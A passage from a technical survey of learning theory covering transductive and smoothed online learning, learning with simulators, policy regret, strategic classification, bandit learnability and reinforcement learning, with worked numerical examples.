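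ERM is no longer safe here. In a modified version of the example, crate k holds 2^k papayas, and at least half of the papayas in the one good crate are tasty. If the sample contains no tasty papayas, ERM still has to return a rule that labels at least half of the papayas in some crate as tasty. Bousquet and colleagues construct a distribution for which a bad choice of crate makes ERM's error fall arbitrarily slowly, even though another learner achieves an exponential rate.

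The trees also matter for data that are neither independent nor adversarial. Hanneke and Wang study when a learner's average number of mistakes per round tends to zero on general data processes. If a class has no infinite VCL tree, then every process has a learner, designed for that process, that achieves this. A single learner can achieve it for every process exactly when the class has no infinite mistake tree.

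*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) studies the transductive game, where the learner knows all the instances in advance, with possibly infinitely many labels. For each class, the best guarantee on the number of mistakes is either a constant for each sequence, logarithmic in the number of rounds, or no better than linear. With infinitely many labels, the ordinary trees no longer separate these cases. The trees must also meet a condition ensuring that later instances do not reveal earlier labels.

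### Learning without a bound in advance

None of these guarantees lets the learner calculate in advance how much data it will need, because that depends on the true hypothesis or the distribution, neither of which the learner knows. Structural risk minimisation still gives a bound on the true error of the chosen rule once the data are in, but the rates of Bousquet and colleagues do not, because their constants depend on the unknown distribution.

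With independent data this matters less than it seems, because we can test the result. The Inception network labelled 85.75 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. If nobody used those images to choose the network, its true accuracy is at least 84.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whatever its VC dimension. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that the penalty for description length disappears when the test data played no part in choosing the model. Such a test does not show why the network succeeded or how many images another task would need.

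In the online game, a test offers no such assurance, because later instances need not resemble earlier ones. Mistakes can come late even when the mistake bound is known, and here it is unknown. Suppose a learner for thresholds on the whole numbers predicts 0 until it sees a label of 1. If the first instance labeled 1 is one billion, the learner makes a mistake there and may make up to 29 more. The limit would be higher if that instance were larger, and the learner cannot tell from the earlier rounds how high it will be.

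## Weaker adversaries that make finite VC dimension enough again

The adversary can keep bisecting the thresholds because the learner never knows which instance comes next, and each instance can fall exactly in the gap where the cut point may still lie. Theorists have limited this power without going back to independent data by announcing the instances in advance, adding some randomness to them, or giving the learner a simulator of the source that produces them. Finite VC dimension is then enough for online learning again, but these conditions suit some data streams much better than others.

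### Announcing the instances in advance

Shai Ben-David, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour introduced the transductive game in the 1990s. The adversary reveals the list of all T instances in advance, but it may still choose each label after seeing the prediction, as long as some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels.

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label the list in at most (eT/d)^d ways, so halving makes at most d log₂(eT/d) mistakes. Papaya rectangles have VC dimension 4, and the exact sum in the lemma limits halving to 35 mistakes on a list of 1,000 papayas and 75 on a list of a million.

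The bisecting adversary is much weaker when it has to publish its list of instances in advance. In the usual game it shows only ten of the 1,023 midpoints in a bisection tree of depth 10. A published list has to contain all of them, level by level from the top, because the adversary might need any of them. At each level only one midpoint lies where the cut point may still be, so the 1,023 instances force only ten mistakes. Thresholds can label the list in 1,024 ways, so the halving algorithm never makes more than ten mistakes on it. The order also matters, because if the same numbers come in increasing order, a learner that predicts 0 until it sees a label of 1, and 1 after that, makes at most one mistake.

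Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, proved that the number of mistakes can grow in only three ways.

| Class | Mistakes the adversary can force on T instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | T | All labellings |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | Order log T | Thresholds on [0,1] |
| Finite Littlestone dimension | A fixed number | Point functions |

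For a class of infinite VC dimension, the adversary lists a shattered set and contradicts every prediction. The lower bound in the middle row uses the long threshold patterns from the privacy proof. The adversary can list their midpoints in the order above. Therefore, no class can have a growth rate between a constant and log T.

When the labels are arbitrary, Hedge over the same candidates has regret at most of order √(dT log T), and no learner can guarantee less than order √(dT). For thresholds and a list of 10,000 instances, Hedge's regret is at most about 215, while an unrestricted adversary can force a regret of 5,000.

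In some real tasks, the learner does have a list of the instances in advance. Hanneke and his co-authors describe an airport that knows its flight schedule and must decide each day whether to put extra officers on passport control. Last-minute bookings and cancellations also affect the number of passengers, so no rule based on the schedule alone will be right every day, and the relevant bound is the agnostic one. The setting also allows passengers to react to the staffing, for example by avoiding the airport after a day of long queues, because labels may depend on earlier predictions. Spam filtering doesn't fit this setting, because nobody can list future messages in advance.

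### How much the list can save

If the Littlestone dimension d is finite, the learner can guarantee at most d mistakes without a list. For some classes the list doesn't help. With the class of all labellings of d points, for example, the adversary lists the d points and forces d mistakes. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour found a class for which the list reduces the number of mistakes to 2d/3, but for every class in general they could only prove that the adversary can still force about √(log d) mistakes.

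*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap by showing that every class of Littlestone dimension d requires at least order √d mistakes, and that order √d is enough for some classes. If d is 10,000, a list can at best reduce the number of mistakes to the order of 100. The best earlier lower bound, of order log d, allowed for a reduction to the order of 13.

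The adversary in the lower bound passes up some mistakes it could force. Suppose only one surviving hypothesis gives the next instance label 1, and the learner predicts 0. Announcing 1 would force a mistake but leave a single hypothesis, so the adversary could force no more mistakes. It therefore contradicts the learner only if at least a fraction ε of the surviving hypotheses give each label, and otherwise announces the majority label. It starts with 2^d hypotheses, one for each path in a mistake tree. Chase and his co-authors construct a list of roughly 2^√d instances whose labels always leave exactly one hypothesis at the end. They set ε to roughly 2^(−√d), so the rounds without a forced mistake eliminate few hypotheses in total. Each forced mistake divides the number of survivors by at most about 2^√d, so reducing 2^d hypotheses to one takes about √d forced mistakes.

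The upper bound uses a class that is hard to learn without the list and easy with it. Each hypothesis follows its own path through a mistake tree of depth d and gives the instances on that path the labels the path requires. Its label for every other instance is chosen randomly when the class is built, and is 1 with probability 2^(−√d) and 0 otherwise. Without the list, the adversary can walk down the tree and force d mistakes.

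With a list, the learner can predict 0 for instances off the path and will rarely be wrong. Each of these labels also reveals a little about which hypothesis is true. After about 2^√d labels, so few hypotheses remain that halving finishes with order √d mistakes. Before that point, the learner uses the list to count how many of the early instances lie below each branch. It predicts so that a mistake on the path rules out at least a third of the early instances that could still be on it, which again limits these mistakes to order √d. (It may not know whether an instance is on the path, so it runs experts with different assumptions and combines them.)

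The square root comes from balancing two kinds of mistake. If the random 1s had probability 2^(−k), the adversary could force about d/k mistakes off the path or k/2 on it. The larger of these numbers is smallest when k is about √d. The construction uses about 2^d instances, and it is not known whether an efficient learner can achieve the same saving on some class.

### Blurring the instances

In 2011 Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari proposed adding some randomness to the adversary's instances. They borrowed the idea from *smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had introduced for algorithms that are fast on almost every input but very slow on a few contrived ones. In the modern version, the adversary chooses a probability distribution in each round and the instance is a random draw from it. The distribution is *σ-smooth*, for a number σ between 0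 and 1, if

probability of A ≤ (probability of A under the uniform distribution) / σ, for every region A

With σ = 1, the adversary must use the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, it can draw a papaya's softness from any interval of width 0.01, but not from a narrower one. A *smooth adversary* may choose each distribution after seeing all earlier instances, labels and predictions, and it may choose any labels.

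To see the effect of this restriction, suppose some threshold fits the labels and the learner always cuts in the middle of the gap that still contains the true cut point. Each mistake at least halves the gap. After 17 mistakes the gap is narrower than 0.00001, so with σ = 0.01 each later instance lands in it with probability below 0.001. The expected number of mistakes in 1,000 rounds is therefore below 18, whereas an unrestricted adversary could force 1,000.

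For other classes and arbitrary labels, the learner runs Hedge on a *finite cover*, a finite list of hypotheses. Every hypothesis in H has a stand-in on the list that disagrees with it only on a region of uniform probability at most ε. A class of VC dimension d has a cover with at most (41/ε)^d members. In each round, a smooth adversary picks a point where the two disagree with probability at most ε/σ, so on average the stand-in makes at most εT/σ more mistakes than the original.

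With 10,000 rounds, σ = 0.01 and a cover of a million evenly spaced thresholds, Hedge's regret is at most 263, and using the stand-in adds at most one expected mistake. The learner therefore makes at most 264 more mistakes in expectation than any threshold chosen before the game. If σ falls to one in a million, a cover of ten billion thresholds raises this bound only to about 340.

However, regret compares the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight, so every stand-in has to be accurate on the same sequence. Uniform convergence guarantees this for independent instances, but an adaptive adversary can make each instance depend on the earlier ones. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) solves this problem by constructing a larger set of independent instances that contains the adversary's instances with high probability.

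Suppose the adversary wants a uniform draw from a region S of probability σ. We draw k independent points from the uniform distribution. If any fall in S, we pick one of those at random, which gives a uniform draw from S. The method fails only if all k points miss S, which has probability (1 − σ)^k. Every smooth distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions on regions of probability at least σ, so the method works for all of them. With σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, the chance of even one failure in 10,000 rounds is less than 1 in 50,000. If no round fails, the adversary's 10,000 instances are all part of a set of 20 million independent points. Adding points cannot reduce the number of disagreements between a hypothesis and its stand-in, so a bound for the larger set also holds for the adversary's sequence.

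The regret is of order √(dT log(T/(dσ))), up to a smaller additive term and very slowly growing factors. Haghtalab and co-authors also show that for some classes the regret is at least of order √(dT log(1/(dσ))). In the proof of this lower bound, the adversary cuts [0,1] into 1/σ equal pieces and treats each piece as a single instance. Thresholds on these pieces have a Littlestone dimension of about log₂(1/σ), so smoothness limits the adversary much as finite precision does.

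Adam Block and co-authors extended the theory in 2022 to learners that predict numbers. As *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) reports, a class of numerical predictors is learnable against a smooth adversary if its *fat-shattering dimension* is finite. This version of the VC dimension for numerical predictions ignores differences below a chosen size.

### When the learner does not know the base distribution

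The definition allows any base distribution in place of the uniform one, but the learner above has to know that distribution to build the cover. In 2024 Block, Rakhlin and Abhishek Shetty showed that plain ERM works without this knowledge in the realizable case. ERM fails when the labels are arbitrary, because a single new label can reverse its choice and the adversary can exploit every reversal. In 2025 Moïse Blanchard found a learner that handles arbitrary labels without knowing the base distribution, but it is not efficient.

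*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, October 2026) gives an efficient learner. It writes the past labels as +1 and −1, adds a fresh random number from a standard bell curve to each, and runs ERM on the result. On average, this reverses about 16 per cent of the labels and changes the weight of the others. The noise makes the learner's choice partly random, and one more label changes the probability of each choice only slightly. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed this form of the algorithm after the researchers and an earlier model had reached a bound that grows as T^(3/4).

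The learner calls ERM once per round and does not need to know the base distribution, σ or T. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithms, which is within a factor of √d of the best possible. The regret is larger than with a known base distribution because 1/σ now appears directly under the square root, and no learner can avoid this when the distribution is unknown. With σ at one in a million and 10,000 rounds, √(T/σ) is 100,000, which is more than the number of rounds. The corresponding figure for a known base distribution was 340.

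The size of σ therefore matters a great deal in practice. If a sensor measures softness with a random error spread evenly over a width of 0.01, then σ is 0.01. But if an instance consists of 100 such measurements with independent errors, σ is 10^(−200). The bound for an unknown base distribution is then useless, while with a known one the logarithm of 1/σ is only about 460, so the learner needs several hundred times more rounds.

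A weaker condition than smoothness is also enough. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, by Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, considers an adversary restricted to some family of distributions. Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against this adversary exactly when there is a base distribution such that any region with small enough base probability also has small probability under every distribution in the family. The second probability no longer has to be at most a fixed multiple of the first. Equivalently, for every ε > 0, there is a limit to how many disjoint regions can each have probability at least ε under some distribution in the family. For a σ-smooth adversary, the limit is 1/(σε).

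This limit is necessary because an adversary with infinitely many separate regions, each of which it can hit with probability ε, can force mistakes in a fixed fraction of the rounds even when the VC dimension is 1. Suppose each region is assigned a different rational number, and each rule gives label 1 to all regions up to some number. These rules have VC dimension 1, but the adversary can keep bisecting them, region by region. A spammer who can always write a message unlike any earlier one comes close to this. Messages have finite length, so there is a limit in principle, but it is far too large for the bounds to help.

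### Simulating the source of the data

Daily weather readings depend on one another, but no adversary chooses them to make a learner err, and meteorologists can simulate them. *Learning with Simulators*, by Voitovych and colleagues, generalizes this situation. Before the game starts, nature must fix a labelling rule f* and then draw the whole sequence of T instances from some distribution P*. The instances may depend on one another in any way. The learner has a simulator that produces sample sequences from a distribution P close to P*. In the weather example, the instances could be daily readings, and the label could indicate whether a certain road floods.

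The learner pools instances from many simulated sequences and lists every labelling of the pool that H allows. It trains one rule on each labelling, using the majority-of-three method, and then runs a version of Hedge on these rules. In the realizable case, one of the labellings is the one f* gives, and the rule trained on it disagrees with f* only on instances that are rare in the simulation. The expected number of disagreements on the real sequence is the sum of the probabilities of disagreement in each round, however strongly the rounds depend on one another, so the learner does not need them to be independent.

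The regret after drawing N simulated sequences is at most of order

d log T + dT/N + d × KL + KL × T / log(1 + N/T)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of P* from P. It is the average, over real sequences, of the logarithm of the ratio of a sequence's probability under P* to its probability under P. If the simulator is exact, the divergence is zero, and N = T samples give a regret of order d log T, about the same as with independent data.

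Errors in the simulator make the last term large. With T = 1,000 and KL = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the term is about 10 for a million simulated sequences and still 3.3 for a trillion. Voitovych and his co-authors prove that this trade-off is essentially the best possible.

### One learner for every efficient process

A learner without a simulator of the particular source can use a universal simulator, provided that some program can generate the instances within a known polynomial time limit. The universal simulator chooses a program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and runs it for the permitted time. If the shortest program for the true source has K bits, the simulator produces any given sequence with at least about the true source's probability divided by K² × 2^K.

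For each time limit and each class of finite VC dimension, Voitovych and colleagues thus obtain a single learner that works for all these sources. In the realizable case its regret is of order d log T + d × K² × 2^K, and with an ERM oracle its running time is polynomial in T for fixed d. The method resembles the weighting of all programs in the previous section, but the programs now generate instances instead of labels. The learner also needs only to run the programs, without calculating how likely each one is to have produced the data.

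This result is remarkable in principle because it replaces independence with the assumption that the data come from an efficient computation. But the second term makes the result unusable. For a source with a 100-bit program, that term exceeds 10^34, and a realistic weather model takes far more than 100 bits. Another learner reduces the term to order dK, but its running time is exponential in T.

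### When whole sequences are not enough

If f* is not in the class, samples of whole sequences may be useless, even for thresholds and with an exact simulator. Suppose the learner draws N sequences. Nature divides [0,1] into N intervals and chooses one random bisection sequence inside each. The real sequence is one of these N bisection sequences, chosen at random. Within each interval, f* is a threshold at the point to which that interval's sequence converges. f* is not a threshold on all of [0,1], because it returns to 0 at the start of each interval, but some threshold fits the real sequence.

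With probability at least 1/4, none of the learner's N samples is the real sequence. The learner then has no information about where the sequence will turn next, so half of its predictions are wrong on average. Its expected regret is therefore at least T/8.

The learner can overcome this if the simulator accepts the instances seen so far and continues from there. In the example, only one sequence starts in the observed interval, so a single continuation reveals all the remaining instances. In general, a learner with this *conditional sampling* can achieve regret of order √(dT(1 + KL)) for arbitrary f*, using polynomially many samples and ERM calls. In each round, the learner simulates possible futures, gives them random labels, and calculates how well H could fit the past and these futures together, once with the current label set to 0 and once with it set to 1. It uses the difference between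 the two results to set its probability of predicting 1. Simulated futures tend to drift away from the real one, so the learner divides the game into blocks and simulates only to the end of the current block.

One example is a physical system with n measurements, in which an unknown matrix and random noise determine how each state leads to the next. The learner samples matrices that fit the path so far and runs each one forward. The regret grows polynomially with n, whereas bounds based on smoothness grow exponentially. This holds even if the effects of the starting point never fade, and the learner never needs an accurate estimate of the matrix.

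KL measures the mismatch over the whole sequence, and the regret per round shrinks to zero only if KL grows more slowly than T. A simulator with a small but constant error in every round does not meet this condition, and weather models and language models probably have such errors. If the error adds 0.01 to KL per round, the bound for thresholds stays near one extra mistake in every ten rounds, again ignoring constants. A better algorithm would not remove this problem, because Voitovych et al. show that regret of order √(T × KL) is unavoidable in general.

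### When labels respond to the learner or to the future

The requirement that nature fix f* before drawing the sequence is as important as the simulator. Suppose the instances follow a random bisection of [0,1], where a coin flip after each midpoint decides whether to go left or right. If the true cut point is fixed beforehand, the sequence soon enters a half that doesn't contain it, and the learner knows every label after that. The learner is unsure of the label with probability 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on, so its expected number of mistakes is at most two.

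If each label records which way the sequence will turn next, the problem becomes the earlier bisection search for a random cut point, in which half of the predictions are wrong on average. The distribution of the instances has not changed, and knowing it exactly does not help the learner. The calculation for the simulated pool no longer applies, because it averages over sequences for one fixed rule, and here the rule depends on the sequence.

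With conditional sampling, Voitovych and colleagues can relax this requirement. The labels may then depend on past instances and on the learner's predictions, but not on future instances. The settings differ in what may respond to the learner:

| Setting | Can later instances depend on the learner's predictions? | Can labels depend on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Published list | No | Yes |
| Smooth adversary | Yes, through the choice of smooth distribution | Yes |
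| Simulator of whole sequences | No | No |
| Simulator with conditional sampling | No | Yes |

Flood prediction fits the simulator settings well because neither the weather nor the road responds to a forecast. Trading does not fit well, because a program that predicts a price rise and buys can itself raise the price, which affects both the label and the next instance. A simulator that leaves out the program's orders then generates the wrong sequence.

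A film recommender also changes what its users watch and like. If each instance consists only of a film from a catalogue of 10,000, every distribution over the catalogue is smooth with σ = 1/10,000, so the guarantee for smooth adversaries applies without any assumption about the users. But, as with the spam filter, a recommender with low regret might still have made fewer mistakes if other recommendations had led users to different tastes.

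## Agents whose actions change the data they receive

In the classical game, the learner sees the correct label after every round, and regret compares it with other rules on the sequence that occurred. An agent whose actions change the data it receives often has neither advantage. The film recommender, for example, never sees how its users would have reacted to films it did not suggest, and it can change their tastes. Either difference can make learning very slow or impossible, even for a class with small VC and Littlestone dimensions.

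The difficulty arises when the learner's own choices affect what it sees, not from dependence over time alone. *The Complexity of Sequential Prediction in Dynamical Systems* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) studies a learner that watches a changing system, such as a network of genes, and predicts its next state without influencing it. In the agnostic case, a class of possible laws for the system is learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

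### Comparing with what would have happened

As in the spam filter example, low regret may be a poor sign of how well an agent did when an adversary reacts to its actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) study this problem in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In their game, the agent chooses an action in each round and receives a loss between 0 and 1 that may depend on all its actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the agent's total loss with the total it would have received by taking the same alternative action in every round, but it calculates each round's alternative loss using the agent's real past actions.

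An agent can even keep its regret low by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action always causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the agent does then. An agent that keeps repeating this action loses in almost every round, but every alternative evaluated on the same history also loses in those rounds. Its regret therefore stays constant, even though it has learned nothing useful.

Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* instead:

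policy regret after T rounds = (expected total loss of the agent) − (total loss if it had played the best fixed action from the start)

The second term includes the adversary's reactions to that fixed action.

No agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary. Suppose there are two actions. The adversary works out which one the agent is more likely to choose first, which has probability at least 1/2. The loss in round 1 is 0. In every later round, whatever the agent does, the loss is 1 if it began with the likelier action and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected loss is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, while playing the other action throughout would have given a loss of 0. Ordinary regret is zero in this game because both actions have the same loss in any given round. With ten actions, the adversary can set the later losses to 0 only if the agent began with its least likely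 first action, and policy regret after 1,000 rounds is then at least 899.

The agent in this proof cannot undo its first action. An agent can do better if the loss depends only on its current action and the last m actions, as when switching actions adds to the loss (m = 1). Arora and colleagues make the agent repeat each action for a block of rounds and pass the block's average loss to an ordinary *bandit* algorithm, which receives only the loss of the action it takes. Earlier blocks can affect only the first m rounds of each block. Longer blocks reduce the share of rounds affected but leave fewer blocks to learn from, and the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of 75 rounds give a bound of about 40,000. Without blocks, the bandit algorithm's bound on ordinary regret is about 3,100.

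In repeated games, minimising the two kinds of regret can lead to opposite behaviour. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each of two players earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, but defecting always earns a player more within a single round. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Two such players earn 0.6 each in every round, yet their ordinary regret grows linearly, because defecting against the opponent's recorded cooperation would have earned more each time. Ordinary regret does not account for the opponent's response, which would have been to start defecting too. When both players minimise ordinary regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round.

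Liu and colleagues compare the player with strategies that may react to the history of play. They prove that sublinear regret then requires limits on how much the comparison strategy changes over time and on the memory length of both that strategy and the opponents.

### People who adapt to a classifier

Working out how another rule would have done is easier when people react only to the current rule and the learner knows what they can change. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024) study this case in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*. A lender announces a rule, and each applicant then alters their profile, within limits, to be accepted. A graph records which profiles can be changed into which others. The lender sees only the altered profile and afterwards learns whether its decision was right. Regret compares the lender's mistakes with those the best rule in the class would have made, given how the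 same applicants would have responded to that rule.

Ahmadi and colleagues adapt the mistake tree to allow for these disguises. The *strategic Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest such tree, and it equals the best mistake bound for deterministic learners in the realizable case.

This dimension can be far larger than the ordinary one. Suppose there are 1,000 special profiles and one general profile. Anyone with the general profile can pass for any special one, and anyone with a special profile can pass for the general one, but nobody can move directly between special profiles. Each rule in the class accepts a single special profile. Without disguises these are point functions, and the lender needs to make only one mistake. With disguises, an adversary can make every choice go wrong:

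- If the lender accepts the general profile, an unsuitable applicant uses it, and the lender cannot tell which special profile the applicant really has.
- If the lender rejects everyone, it turns away a general applicant whom the correct rule would have let in, and again learns nothing about which rule is correct.
- If the lender accepts some special profiles but not the general one, its mistake rules out at most one of them.

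The adversary can therefore force 999 mistakes.

### The combination lock

Now suppose the agent's actions don't affect later rounds, so ordinary regret and policy regret are equal, but the agent sees only the result of the action it tried. A lock with a 20-bit code shows how much the limited feedback matters.

A code labels each of 20 positions with 0 or 1, and the class of all 1,048,576 codes contains every such labelling. The class therefore has VC dimension 20 and Littlestone dimension 20. A learner that predicts one digit at a time and sees the correct digit after each prediction makes at most 20 mistakes.

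An agent that has to enter a whole code, and learns only whether the lock opened, rules out one code with each failure. Until it succeeds, it sees the same thing whatever the code is, so a deterministic agent works through a fixed list of guesses. A randomly chosen code is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, so the agent needs about 524,000 tries on average. Shuffling the list does not lower this average.

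The difference comes entirely from the feedback:

| What the agent learns after each try | Tries needed to open the lock |
|---|---|
| The complete correct code | At most 2 |
| The position of the first wrong digit | At most 21 |
| Only whether the lock opened | About 524,000 on average |

All three rows have the same class of codes and the same dimension, so the dimension cannot tell us how hard the task is.

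With infinitely many actions, even a class of dimension 1 can be impossible to learn. Suppose the agent picks a whole number on each try, and exactly one number earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The possible reward functions are the point functions, which have dimension 1, but no fixed number of tries guarantees that the agent will find the rewarding number on its own.

A rewarding action can also be easy to find when the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the actions are the points of [0,1], and the rewarding ones can be any set that makes up exactly half of the interval. The class of all such sets has infinite VC dimension, but an action chosen uniformly at random is rewarding with probability 1/2, so ten independent tries find a rewarding one with probability above 99.9 per cent.

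In classification, a suitable dimension can still determine what is learnable when the learner finds out only whether its answer was right. This feedback reveals the correct label when there are two labels, but it can be much less informative when there are more. Suppose one of 1,000 rules is correct, and each rule always gives its own label. A learner that sees the correct label after each answer makes at most one mistake, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" may make 999. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023) proves that a modified Littlestone dimension still determines which classes are learnable online, even with infinitely many labels. For independent examples in the realizable case, *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a dimension that nearly determines the number of examples needed. The paper attributes this result to the sparse rewards of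 classification, where only the correct label is rewarded. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (November 2026) shows that with finitely many labels, several of which may be correct, right-or-wrong feedback does not change which classes are learnable.

### Why no simple dimension covers every bandit problem

In a general bandit problem, the agent knows a class of possible reward functions that each assign every action a reward between 0 and 1. It has to find an action whose reward is within ε of the best, using a bounded number of tries. Hanneke and Yang proved in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (2023) that for some classes, the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether this is possible.

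The undecidable problem from 2019, finding a finite set that covers most of an unknown distribution, can be translated into a bandit problem. Each distribution becomes a family of reward functions. One group of actions represents the finite sets, and the agent earns more by choosing a set that covers more of the distribution. The agent can collect data by choosing actions at random from a second group, because each reward then encodes a random draw from the distribution. A learner for either problem can then be turned into a learner for the other.

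Hanneke and Yang conclude that no criterion for all bandit problems can be both simple and explicit, and that researchers should look for families of problems that have such a criterion. They give one example, the family of problems in which every reward is 0 or 1 and there is no noise. For these problems, a measure related to how many examples a teacher needs to identify a hypothesis determines the number of tries the learner needs.

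*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) gives a much shorter argument that applies even to finite classes. For the VC dimension and similar quantities, a finite set of instances can be enough to prove that the dimension is at least d. If a class has such a set of actions, we can change the reward of one action outside the set so that it encodes the location of the best action. The original set is still enough to prove that the dimension is at least d, but the agent now needs only two tries, one to read the location and one to check it. In the lock example, this would mean adding a button whose reward reveals the code. So no dimension of this kind can determine how many tries a class requires.

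Brukhim and colleagues also construct a class in which two tries are enough to find the best action, but no efficient algorithm can find it unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Fitting a reward function to past observations is already easy for this class, so an ERM oracle would not help.

A hidden message in a reward is useful only if the agent can read the reward exactly. With enough noise, a general criterion becomes possible again. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) gives one, allowing any noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and leaves their averages unchanged. Suppose an agent with no data picks one action at random from a fixed probability distribution. For each α above zero, let v(α) be the highest probability of picking an action within α of the best that the agent can guarantee, whichever reward function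 in F is the true one, by choosing the distribution well. If no distribution attains the maximum, v(α) is the limit of what distributions can guarantee. The class F is learnable exactly when v(α) is above zero for every α.

If v(α) is positive, the agent can draw roughly 1/v(α) actions at random, test each one repeatedly and keep the best. Conversely, suppose a learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after T tries. We can run it without an environment and use a fair coin flip to set each reward to 0 or 1. With probability 2^(−T), these rewards match those the true environment would have given. The learner's final choice is therefore good with probability at least (1 − δ)2^(−T), whichever reward function is the true one, so v(α) is positive.

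The criterion only loosely limits how many tries learning takes, which can be anywhere from about log(1/v) to about 1/v. For the lock, v is about one in a million, so the range is from about 20 tries to about a million. Hanneke and Wang show that both extremes occur. In the fast case, the rewards of intermediate actions lead the agent step by step to the best action.

If an adversary may choose a new reward function from F in every round, the condition must also hold for averages of these functions. Hanneke and Wang (2026) prove this in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* and give the half-interval class as an example where the two conditions differ. The adversary picks two reward functions that are opposite everywhere except at one hidden action, which both reward, and chooses between them at random in each round. Every other action then succeeds half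 the time, so the agent has almost no chance of finding the one that always succeeds.

Their criterion is the same whether the adversary fixes the reward functions in advance or reacts to the agent. But they use ordinary regret, under which every problem with two actions is learnable. As proved above, policy regret can be linear even with two actions.

### Measuring how much each action reveals

A good agent can afford a poor action if the result teaches it something. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin made this trade-off precise in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) with the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC). A *model* predicts the distribution of what the agent will observe after each action. Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the true model. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions, and an opponent then chooses the true model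 M from the class. The coefficient is the value of this game when the agent tries to minimise, and the opponent to maximise, the average of

(reward lost by not taking M's best action) − γ × (squared distance between the predictions of M and M̄ for the action taken)

Here γ is a positive number that sets the weight given to information. The distance is the *Hellinger distance*, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A low coefficient means that whenever the agent would lose much reward, it would also see strong evidence against its current estimate.

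If M̄ predicts that no code opens the lock, the agent's best strategy is to choose uniformly among the codes, which gives a coefficient of 1 − (1 + γ)/1,048,576. The coefficient stays near 1 until γ approaches a million, because almost every try fails, as M̄ predicted. If every try displayed the correct code, the coefficient would be at most zero once γ reached 2, for any M̄ that is a mixture of the possible codes.

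The coefficient gives both lower and upper bounds on regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a 2023 monograph, stresses that it also determines how much the algorithm should explore. In statistical learning one method, ERM, is nearly always enough, but an interactive agent needs an exploration strategy suited to its class.

The lower and upper bounds do not match in general. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, explain that the DEC measures the difficulty of exploring but misses part of the difficulty of estimating. For example, if rewards are a linear function of d features, the agent needs about d²/ε² tries, but the lower bound from the DEC is only d/ε². Chen and colleagues add a second quantity, the *fractional covering number*, which closes the gap up to polynomial factors when the class of models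 contains all mixtures of its members. For other classes, *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) still describes the gap as largely unsolved.

### Policies that act over many steps

In *reinforcement learning*, each action also affects which situation, or *state*, comes next. The agent plays episodes of H steps and receives rewards along the way. Given a class of policies, it has to find one whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the class.

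Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure a policy class by its *spanning capacity*. This is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in the class, taken together, reach at any single step of any deterministic environment.

Each code of the lock is a policy that plays a fixed sequence of 20 actions whatever it observes. In an environment where every sequence leads to a different place, these policies reach 1,048,576 state-action pairs at the last step, which is their spanning capacity. Another class contains policies that each take action 1 in one particular state and action 0 in all others. There may be billions of them, but in any one environment each follows the same path until it reaches its special state. They can leave that path at only 20 points, which gives 21 paths including the shared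 one, so their capacity is 21.

If the agent has a simulator that it can start from any state with any action, the spanning capacity determines the number of samples it needs, up to a factor of H times the logarithm of the number of policies. The proof of the lower bound uses a problem in which a reward is hidden at one of the reachable state-action pairs. Each episode can check only one pair, and the number of pairs to search equals the spanning capacity.

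Without a simulator, the agent has to begin every episode at the start, and a small capacity is no longer enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment that presents one of 2^(2H) different locks at random in each episode. The agent almost never sees the same lock twice, so it cannot learn from an earlier failure. For some classes, the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial in H and the capacity. They recover a good guarantee if all the policies also resemble a small core group except in a few states, since the agent can then evaluate many policies on the same data. They left open whether a single condition is both necessary and sufficient.

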